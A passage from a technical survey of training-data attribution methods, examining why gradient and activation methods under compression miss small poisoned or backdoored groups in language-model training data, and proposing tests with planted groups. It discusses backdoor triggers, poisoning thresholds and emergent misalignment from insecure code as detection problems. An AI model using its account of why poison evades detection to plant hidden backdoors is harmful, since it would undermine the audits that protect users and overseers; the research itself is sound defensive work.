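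| TracIn | 3–6% | 4–34% | 72–94% |
| LESS | 6–24% | 90–98% | 36–55% |
| LoGra | 4–8% | 18–36% | 34–88% |
| RepT | 100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

Projection can't be the main reason the gradient methods missed the backdoor. TracIn did no better than chance with the full gradients of the trained parameters, about 2.1 million numbers per example, and LESS did slightly better with gradients projected to 8,192 numbers. On the openly harmful examples, with the same projection size and poisoned share, at least 90% of LESS's top ten were correct, although only about a quarter of its top 250 were. RepT also remained accurate after a random projection to 2,048 numbers.

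Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples, which came from the same collection of instructions. A longer sketch would not solve this. If ordinary content gives the cosines between examples a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shared trigger adds 0.05, even exact cosines would put poisoned examples only half a standard deviation above clean ones. A sketch of 8,192 numbers adds noise of 0.011, which raises the total standard deviation from 0.1 to just 0.1006.

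Response length is another source of error. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that examples with short responses have much larger gradients, so methods that use inner products tend to rank them too high. This may explain part of the gap between TracIn and LESS on the harmful examples, since LESS uses cosine similarity.

RepT's near-perfect result agrees with Nautival's finding that activations located a planted backdoor better than gradients did. But RepT measures similarity and does not estimate the effect of removing a training example. The queries and the poisoned examples all contained the trigger, so a score that only detected the trigger would have done just as well. Such a score is enough to find the poisoned examples, but only once the auditor has a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

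### Gradients follow the form of an answer

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, offer a more general explanation for why gradient methods miss a subtle match. They rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, producing 35 datasets in which task and format varied independently.

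Gradients were computed for 64 examples from each dataset, and each gradient was compressed to 16,384 numbers. Datasets were then compared by their average cosine, with a correction for the variation within each dataset. The cosine was about 0.4 between different tasks with the same kind of answer, and about 0 when the task was the same but the kind of answer differed. This pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

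Kim and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with uncompressed gradients, but projection is very unlikely to explain the result. The typical error at this sketch size is 1/128, or about 0.008, which is one-fiftieth of the effect. The cosines varied by the same amount between datasets that shared neither task nor format.

LESS selected 5% of a fine-tuning collection for a multiple-choice benchmark. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in that selection as in the whole collection. In the data selected for a benchmark that requires written-out reasoning, answers with reasoning were 2.4 times as common as in the whole collection.

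A poisoned example whose answer has an ordinary format will therefore match thousands of clean examples, whatever else it contains. Kim and colleagues used plain gradient similarity and did not test whether inverting the curvature reduces this effect. It should, because a format common to many examples gives its direction a large eigenvalue, and the inverse shrinks gradients along such directions.

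### Removing a property and looking for it again

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test that first uses retraining to show that a behaviour depends on particular data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then deleted all sentences with a certain property from the training data and trained again. They kept only the queries that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong, and checked whether influence scores recovered the deleted sentences.

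Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. One was the use of reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". The full model preferred the correct form in 75% of sentence pairs, but without the relevant sentences it did so in only 50%, the same as guessing.

Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the correct one to isolate the pattern. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the deleted property, with and without a K-FAC approximation of the curvature.

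| Pattern | Without curvature | With K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 77% | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 37% | 50% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 35% | 51% |
| Reflexives | 12% | 30% |

Curvature helped with every pattern, as expected if it restores weight to directions that few examples use. Even so, simple word matching found reflexives perfectly. Some apparent errors were relevant examples. The filter did not delete sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee", but they can help a model learn to use "himself".

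The tests on facts come closest to searching for a truly rare group. Each fact's two entities, such as a city and a country, appeared together at least ten times in the training data. The candidates were five million other sentences plus the ones about the fact, so sentences that mentioned both entities could make up as little as 0.0002% of the total. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both entities, and on Wikipedia at most 26% did, which is still far better than chance. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two.

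Every method in the main tests projected each weight matrix's gradient to 64 by 64 numbers. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored 500,000 sentences per grammatical pattern without random projection, though for only 16 query pairs. The unprojected version did not have the highest precision on any pattern, and its precision was up to six percentage points below that of the best projected version. The projected and unprojected rankings differed considerably, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. Projection changed which sentences ranked highest but did not noticeably reduce the number of correct ones among them. The sample is small, and the test did not include facts.

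In a larger comparison of projected methods, applying the curvature before projecting helped slightly. Average precision over the four patterns was 56% in that order and 54% with a faster method that combines the two steps but damps each side of the layer separately.

### When an approximate ranking is enough

Some harmful training data has no trigger and no fixed response. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such answers back to the insecure code.

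They simplified LoRIF by using only the model's last four blocks of layers, storing 64 numbers per layer, and leaving out the curvature. The training examples were 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 similar but secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model.

These groups were the same size, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, 86.5% means the averages are 1.56 standard deviations apart. If a rare group made up 100 of a million examples, about 59,000 clean examples would score higher than the group's typical member. At 60.4%, about 355,000 would score higher.

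Reddy and colleagues varied the projection size in a separate test on mathematics and found little effect, but they did not compare storing one outer product with storing several. They justify leaving out the curvature by saying that they need only a ranking, but inverting the curvature moves rare groups up in that ranking.

An approximate ranking can still be useful for choosing which data to remove. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe responses. The scoring took about an hour on eight processors. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of a standard automated attack on the models' safety training fell from 48% to 37% for the first model, from 38% to 30% for the second and from 48% to 41% for the third. Removing the 20% that a language model had rated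 least safe made almost no difference.

Such broad filtering might even work against a small group. If the separation were as good as in the Mistral test, removing the top 20% would catch about three-quarters of 250 poisoned documents and leave around 59, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet shown that a backdoor would be that easy to separate, and the results on triggered instructions suggest it might not be.

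### Adding up the effects of a group

Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. This sum is often too small, because the model still learns the behaviour from the rest of the group when only one example is missing.

Linear regression shows how large the error can be. Suppose the loss includes a penalty λ on the squared parameters, which has the same effect as damping. If a group has its own direction with eigenvalue σ, the model learns a share σ/(σ + λ) of the behaviour. Removing the whole group eliminates all of the learned behaviour, but the sum of the individual effects predicts only a share λ/(σ + λ) of that reduction. For the rare group in the running example, σ is 0.01.

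| Penalty λ | Share of the behaviour learned | Share of the real effect predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 9% |

The better the model has learned the behaviour, the more the sum underestimates the group, so a successful backdoor is an unfavourable case.

Rescaled influence functions correct the ordinary estimates with little computation by dividing each example's estimated effect by 1 − h before adding up the results. The term h is the example's leverage, which in linear regression is its damped self-influence divided by the number of training examples. An example that resembles no other can have a leverage near 1. If h is 0.99, its real effect is 100 times the ordinary estimate. High-leverage examples are common when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. Rescaling can therefore reveal poisoned examples whose ordinary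 influence estimates are small because the model fits them almost perfectly.

The leverage correction does much less for a group whose members are alike. If 100 examples share one direction, each has a leverage of at most 1/100, so rescaling raises its effect by about 1% at most. To correct for the redundancy, the analyst needs to consider the members together. The exact formula for regression does this by multiplying their effects by (I − H)⁻¹, where H is a table of the members' leverages on one another. For 100 identical members, this recovers the full effect and takes only 10,000 comparisons, but the analyst must already know which examples might form the group.

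Compression weakens both corrections because a short sketch acts like extra damping. If projection halves the self-influence of an example with leverage 0.99, the computed leverage falls to about 0.5 and the correction factor falls from 100 to about 2.

### Compressing a difference

All these methods have to find a rare group among much stronger ordinary patterns. If the analyst can subtract the ordinary patterns first, a rare behaviour can become the leading direction, which truncation will keep.

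The regression example shows why this could work for model weights. A parameter has to move by 1/a along a group's direction to change the output by one unit, where a is the gradient length. Training moves it by s/a, where s is the share of the behaviour that the model learns. The group's size affects only s.

| With λ = 0.001 | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 5 | 0.01 |
| Share of the behaviour learned | 99.98% | 91% |
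| Change in the parameter | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The eigenvalues for the common and rare behaviours differ by a factor of 500, but the parameter changes differ by a factor of only 2.2. If the model already had the common behaviour before fine-tuning, the change for that behaviour is close to zero and the change for the rare one is the largest. Applying SVD to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights therefore ranks behaviours by how much the model had to change to learn them, and much less by how many examples taught them.

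SVD can also find a change that is too small to detect in any single weight. Suppose the difference between two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices is independent noise of size τ in each entry plus one outer-product pattern. In theory, the pattern becomes detectable once its average size per entry exceeds τ/√4,096, or 1/64 of the noise. This suggests that a weight difference could remain useful even between two 4-bit copies. In the earlier example, rounding hid a change of 0.01 under noise about four times as large, so the change was about 1/4 of the noise, well above the limit. The calculation assumes that the rounding errors behave like independent noise and that the change is concentrated in one pattern.

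There is some evidence that backdoors need few directions. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained their models through LoRA adapters, which store the change to a weight matrix separately and restrict it to a low rank, in this case four. Everything the models learned from the 5,000 instructions, including the backdoors, therefore took up at most four directions per matrix. Keeping the top four directions of the change loses nothing, while keeping only the top four of the full weight matrix might well lose the backdoor. However, the backdoor may not have been the strongest of the four, and training all the parameters might not produce an equally compact change.

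Subtraction also helps with queries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare a correct sentence with an almost identical wrong one, which cancels most of what the two have in common. For reflexives and words that need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. An auditor could compare the same prompt with and without a backdoor trigger, but would need to know the trigger.

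### When a clean reference exists

A weight difference contains only the changes made after the reference weights were saved. A company that fine-tunes its own model can keep the original as a reference, and anyone can compare a published fine-tuned model with the open model it came from. This comparison can reveal a backdoor added during fine-tuning, but a backdoor already in the original cancels out. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the reference must come from before or during pretraining, so the difference also includes much or all of what the model has learned.

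Even with a clean original, the backdoor may not rank first. Fine-tuning may also teach new languages or skills, and each one that requires a larger change than the backdoor would rank above it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors often have no clean reference. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and the auditor of an open model may have only its weights. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning data in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the rest.

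For every combination of settings, Hughes and colleagues also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples. Subtracting this control from the poisoned model would leave little besides the backdoor and random differences between training runs. They cite 2026 work by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani that found anomalies in the weights of poisoned models compared with matched clean ones. But outside a benchmark, an auditor could not train a matched control without first finding and removing the poisoned examples.

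Hughes and colleagues searched for the trigger without a reference by inserting each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. This is partly because the researchers had put it on the list, whereas a real auditor could not be sure that any list contained it. Testing every pair of 24,000 tokens would require 576 million candidates.

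Three methods used gradients to construct suspicious inputs. These inputs broke the model's safety training in general, but they didn't activate the backdoor, and none of the three methods found the trigger. No method revealed every backdoor, but many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to manipulate in this general way. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating that as a warning sign even when the trigger is unknown.

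## Measuring what a compressed analysis misses, and reducing the loss

An attribution method that has lost information about a rare group still ranks all the training data, so its output doesn't show the loss. Detecting the loss requires a test whose result depends on that group. LDS, the score used in most of the comparisons so far, rarely depends on such a group.

### Why LDS can overlook a rare group

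LDS compares models retrained on random halves of the data. A random half keeps, on average, 50 examples from a group of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that it removes all 100 is about 1 in 10³⁰, so in practice LDS never includes a model trained without any of the group.

Whether a model sees 45 or 55 members of the rare group may hardly matter. In the regression example with a penalty of 0.001, a model trained on half the data learns 90.0% of the group's behaviour if it sees 45 members, 90.9% if it sees 50, and 91.7% if it sees 55. Removing the whole group would reduce that figure to zero. LDS therefore depends on changes of about one percentage point to measure the group's influence, and chance differences between training runs can easily hide changes that small.

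Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large those chance differences are. They retrained models on each subset 20 or 40 times and compared the variance between repeated runs with the variance between subsets. For the median query, the ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. If the ratio is r and the evaluator averages R runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by

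√(1 + r/R).

On CIFAR-10, a single run per subset would show only 48% of the true correlation for ordinary queries, and five runs would show 77%. The ratio would probably be much higher for a query that depends on a small, well-learned group, because the outcome changes so little between subsets.

LDS then averages the correlations over queries. Vary and colleagues used 481 queries for GPT-2. If queries resemble the training data, an average of only 0.05 of those queries would depend on a group that makes up 0.01% of the data. Even if one such query were present, a drop in its correlation from 1 to 0 would lower the average by only 0.002.

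### Published criticism of random subsets

Researchers had identified the problem with random subsets before LDS existed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that removing a random subset, even a fairly large one, should change the model's parameters little, so influence estimates should be accurate. Analysts usually want to know about coherent groups, such as all the examples from one source. The paper tests coherent groups of 0.25% to 25% of the data and finds that influence functions rank their effects well but usually underestimate them. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) similarly removes clusters of similar examples and sets with high estimated influence, as well as random subsets. However, even a group that makes up 0.25% of the data is 25 times as common as the rare group in the running example.

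*Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper about image generators, objects that LDS leaves too many relevant examples in the training set. A generator can reproduce a concept after seeing a few examples, so removing half of the relevant ones may barely change its output, and the measured influence is too small. The paper wrongly describes LDS as removing the most influential half of the data, but the objection is at least as strong when the half is random, as in LDS. This could happen even with a small group, such as the 500 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. A random half of the training set would contain about 250 of them, which was enough to plant the backdoor at every model size. Every retrained model would then have the backdoor, so LDS would have almost no variation to explain.

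LDS also tests only predictions that add up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different joint effects can produce identical individual scores. For example, a behaviour might need two documents together, or either one might be enough. Dividing the credit equally gives each document a score of one half in both cases. When only one document is present, that score predicts half the effect, but the real effect is zero in the first case and complete in the second.

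Vary and colleagues reproduce the usual five-run LDS score with two to five times fewer retrainings by estimating the variance between repeated runs and subtracting it. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score is as accurate with 32 subsets as the uncorrected score is with 96. But all their subsets are random halves of the training data, so the corrected score still doesn't measure what happens when a whole group is removed.

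### What agreement with uncompressed rankings shows

LDS is still a reasonable measure for ordinary queries, but checking agreement with the uncompressed EK-FAC ranking takes less compute and tracks LDS well. In the GPT-2 tests by Heo and colleagues, LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement on the top 20 examples of that ranking, and of 0.84 with agreement on the full ranking. An analyst can therefore compare compression settings for typical queries without retraining, preferably by looking at the top of the list.

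The correlations don't show that either measure would detect a missing rare group. Both are averages over the same ordinary queries, so a failure that affects one query in 10,000 would change neither. Storage per example also ranged from 12 KB to 1,536 KB, and more storage tends to improve both measures, which probably explains part of the correlation. The uncompressed scores are damped too, so if damping has already pushed a group down the reference ranking, a compressed method can agree with that ranking and still miss the group.

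The same comparison can test for rare groups if the analyst chooses queries that depend on a known group and includes its members among the candidates.

### Benchmarks with known answers

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) test attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. They consider that LDS takes too much compute for large models, and argue that retraining scores don't show whether a method is useful in a particular application.

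The test with unsafe examples most resembles a search for a rare group. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, trained models on the mixture, and ranked the training examples using separate unsafe examples as queries. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to unsafe requests, such as refusals. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and below about 0.01 for a random ranking. The attribution results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard is a separate safety classifier.

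| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Activation similarity finds the harmful group almost perfectly when the test contains no refusals. Adding refusals, which look similar but have the opposite intent, removes much of that advantage, so a test without such distractors can badly overstate how well a method finds a harmful group.

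For tracing facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data with related but incorrect ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft, so that word matching would not be enough. On the same model, word matching ranked 31% of the relevant examples in the top 50, while cosine similarity between gradients ranked 63% in the top 50.

The benchmark doesn't vary the amount of compression, and its unsafe group is up to 100 times as common as the rare group in the running example. But it does show that a better test needs a known group, convincing distractors and a score that depends on finding the group's members.

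Attribution methods can also be compared with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods based on gradients, activations, text embeddings or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each combination. For every pair of methods, they measured the similarity of the underlying vectors with CKA, the correlation between the full rankings, and how well one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher. Agreement was mostly higher between methods that use the same kind of information. Pairwise prediction was consistently more than 75% accurate only between such methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

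Agreement between methods is not evidence that either is right, and Schoenegger and Roth chose not to test performance on practical tasks. Their measures would also usually miss a rare group, because a sample of 1,000 documents contains on average 0.1 members of a group that makes up 0.01% of documents, and CKA responds mostly to the strongest components.

High predictability on the pairwise measure doesn't by itself show that two methods would put the same examples at the top. The full rankings from plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible correlation, yet each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This may be because the prediction uses a separate weight for each query, which can be negative, so one ranking can predict another even if it is reversed.

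### Planting a group and measuring recall

An analyst can measure the loss most directly by adding a small group of examples to the training data and checking how many of them the compressed analysis finds. For instance, the analyst could insert 250 documents that pair a trigger with an unusual response, along with distractors that have the same format but an ordinary response.

The analyst then trains two models, one with the group of planted documents and one without it, and keeps the queries on which only the first shows the behaviour. This confirms that the model learned the behaviour from the planted documents, and is similar to the check Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar.

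The group's share of the data should vary while its size stays fixed. Reducing the number of documents would also make the behaviour harder to learn, and the result would not separate that effect from the effect of a smaller share. With 250 documents, increasing the clean data from 25,000 to 2.5 million examples lowers the share from about 1% to 0.01%.

For each share, the analyst runs the attribution at several sketch sizes, ranks, damping values and bit widths. It makes sense to change one setting at a time first and then, because the settings interact, test the combinations intended for real use. For example, a short sketch adds damping, and rounding does more harm when it comes before the curvature weighting. The main result is recall, the proportion of the 250 planted documents that appear in the top 250, plotted against the group's share with one curve per setting.

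An uncompressed run on a small model provides a reference for measuring the loss. Storing the gradients of 2.5 million examples for GPT-2 would take 405 TB, but the analyst can keep the weighted query gradient in memory, score each training gradient as it is computed, and then delete it. If recall is low even without compression, the main problem is the similarity between planted and clean examples, and a longer sketch won't fix it.

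The shape of the recall curves helps identify the cause of the loss. With truncation, recall should fall abruptly when the group's eigenvalue drops below that of the weakest direction kept. For a gradient length of 10 and an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.05, this happens when the group makes up 0.05% of the data. With a random projection and no curvature, recall should fall slowly, because adding clean data only gradually raises the highest false scores.

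One run per setting is not enough because similar documents share most of their projection error, so an analysis that uses a single projection can find nearly all of them or almost none. Hu and colleagues used five independent projections, which is a sensible minimum here too. Analysts who fit directions on a sample should also repeat the fit on newly drawn samples.

A method may find one planted group and miss another, especially one that overlaps more with ordinary data. Planting several unrelated groups in the same model tests the method better and takes little extra work. Even with a separate model for every share, the test needs only a few training runs, compared with the 12,000 that Vary and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 reference scores.

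### Choosing the damping before the sketch size

Hu and colleagues recommend choosing λ first and the sketch size second. The analyst starts with a large sketch and a small validation set, tries a range of λ values and keeps the one that works best on the task. With λ fixed, the analyst then increases the sketch size until it is C times the effective dimension. A value of C between 10 and 100 was enough in their experiments.

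They used LDS to choose λ, but LDS would favour common influences. It also takes so much computation that Wang, Deng and colleagues consider it impractical for tuning settings, although the retrained models can be reused for every λ. Recall of a planted group is a better criterion when looking for rare groups.

Lower damping requires more storage. In the running example, each direction of noise unique to one example has a tiny eigenvalue, but there are a million of these directions, so together they make up nearly all of the effective dimension.

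| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 251 | 2,495 |
| Sketch size for C from 10 to 100 | 2,500–25,000 | 25,000–250,000 |
| Storage for a million examples at 16 bits | 5–50 GB | 50–500 GB |
| Rare member's score relative to a common member's | 185 | 1,002 |
| Rare member's score relative to the unique noise | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Depending on the data, it may matter more that a group stands out from common groups or that it stands out from noise. An experiment with a planted group can determine which.

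Several independent projections help check whether a result is stable, but they don't fully replace a longer sketch. Averaging their scores reduces the random error but not the extra damping that each short sketch adds. If the scores use inverse curvature, it is therefore better to give most of the storage to one long sketch and the rest to a second, shorter one for checking.

### Getting rare groups into the fitting sample

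Changing the sample used to fit the directions for truncation takes almost no extra work. If the analyst suspects that the rare group in the running example exists and includes all 100 members in a sample of 10,000, the group's share rises to 1% and its eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 1. Truncation is then much more likely to keep the group's direction.

But the larger eigenvalue is wrong for influence scores. With λ = 0.1, a member's self-influence would fall from 909 to 91 because the inverse would be computed as if the group were common. To avoid this, the analyst can use the enriched sample to choose the directions but give each group member a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary example when estimating the eigenvalues.

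Sparse autoencoders don't need this correction, since the aim is only to get a dictionary entry for the concept. But getting one takes additional training, and the entries used for the suspected concept are unavailable for other concepts.

An analyst can oversample a group only after suspecting that it exists. Without a suspicion, the analyst can still sample more evenly across sources, languages or dates, which helps if a group is concentrated in one source, language or date. The sample should also come from the data under investigation. Heo and colleagues excluded all candidate examples from the 10,000 conversations on which they fitted EOGP's directions, which is reasonable for a benchmark. In an audit, the same exclusion would prevent the directions from reflecting a group found only among the candidates.

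### Recording what was discarded

Papers usually report the share of total variance that a compressed version keeps. This average reveals little about rare groups, but the share kept for each example can reveal a lot. Calculating it takes only one extra number per example, the squared length of the original vector. If the compression uses perpendicular directions, subtracting the squared length of the kept part gives the squared length of the discarded part.

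In the running example with λ = 0.1, dropping the rare direction from half-whitened gradients barely changes the average loss. But if the analyst sorts the examples by the squared length each lost, the group's 100 members stand out because each lost at least 909, compared with 250 for examples that lost only their unique noise. The group is harder to spot if other long gradients also lie mostly in discarded directions, but those examples may deserve a closer look anyway.

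Storing this number for a million examples takes 2 to 4 MB. The main work is computing the full length before truncation, which is easy for a plain gradient but takes more computation if the lengths depend on the curvature.

The same measurement is useful for queries. If 90% of a query's squared length lies in discarded directions, low scores for every training example are not evidence that no example influenced the query. Search reports should give this percentage next to the results.

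For activations, the analyst can save the full vectors for the tokens that the sparse autoencoder reconstructs worst. Saving 0.1% of a billion tokens takes 262 GB for the 32-layer model described earlier. Ranking tokens by how much their error exceeds the error predicted from ordinary activations would avoid filling this collection with tokens that are always hard to reconstruct.

### Rescoring a shortlist exactly

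An analyst can use a compressed search to select a shortlist, then recompute the full gradients and exact scores for the examples on it. This removes projection and rounding errors from the final scores, so the compressed search only has to get the right examples onto the shortlist, in any order.

The earlier search looked for one example with a true cosine of 0.05 among a million unrelated examples, whose true cosines are assumed to be exactly zero. With 4,096 numbers per sketch, the match scores 3.2 standard deviations of the noise on average. To reach the top 100, it has to beat all but a ten-thousandth of the unrelated examples, which requires a score of about 3.72 standard deviations and happens about 30% of the time. The table gives the chance for longer shortlists and for a sketch twice as long.

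| Shortlist | Score needed, in standard deviations | Chance with 4,096 numbers | Chance with 8,192 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.72 | 30% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 54% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 2.58 | 73% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 94% | 99.8% |

Rescoring 5,000 examples requires recomputing gradients for 0.5% of the data. The analyst can process them one at a time, which needs little storage, but must repeat the work for each new query. Doubling the sketch size increases storage from 8 to 16 GB for a million examples and raises the chance of success with a shortlist of 5,000 from 73% to 97%. The larger sketch is probably the better choice for anyone who expects many queries.

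The chances are the same for a group whose members share one direction, but the members are either all shortlisted or all missed. With a shortlist of 5,000, a group of 100 identical gradients would appear in full for about 73% of random projections and be missing entirely for the rest.

This result depends on the assumption that unrelated examples have a true cosine of zero. If their true cosines vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the match's chance of reaching the top 5,000 with 4,096 numbers falls from 73% to 56%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 31% of the unrelated examples have a higher true cosine than the match, so exact rescoring would rank them above it.

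Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing the shortlisting and rescoring methods from the same family, because methods based on different kinds of information often disagree about which examples matter. Ideally, both should also weight the curvature in the same way, since a shortlist based on plain inner products can leave out examples that would rank highly after inversion.

Rescoring can't recover an example that isn't on the shortlist. If truncation has removed the only direction that connects a rare group to the query, the group's members score about zero and rank near the middle. A shortlist would have to cover roughly half of the training data to include them.
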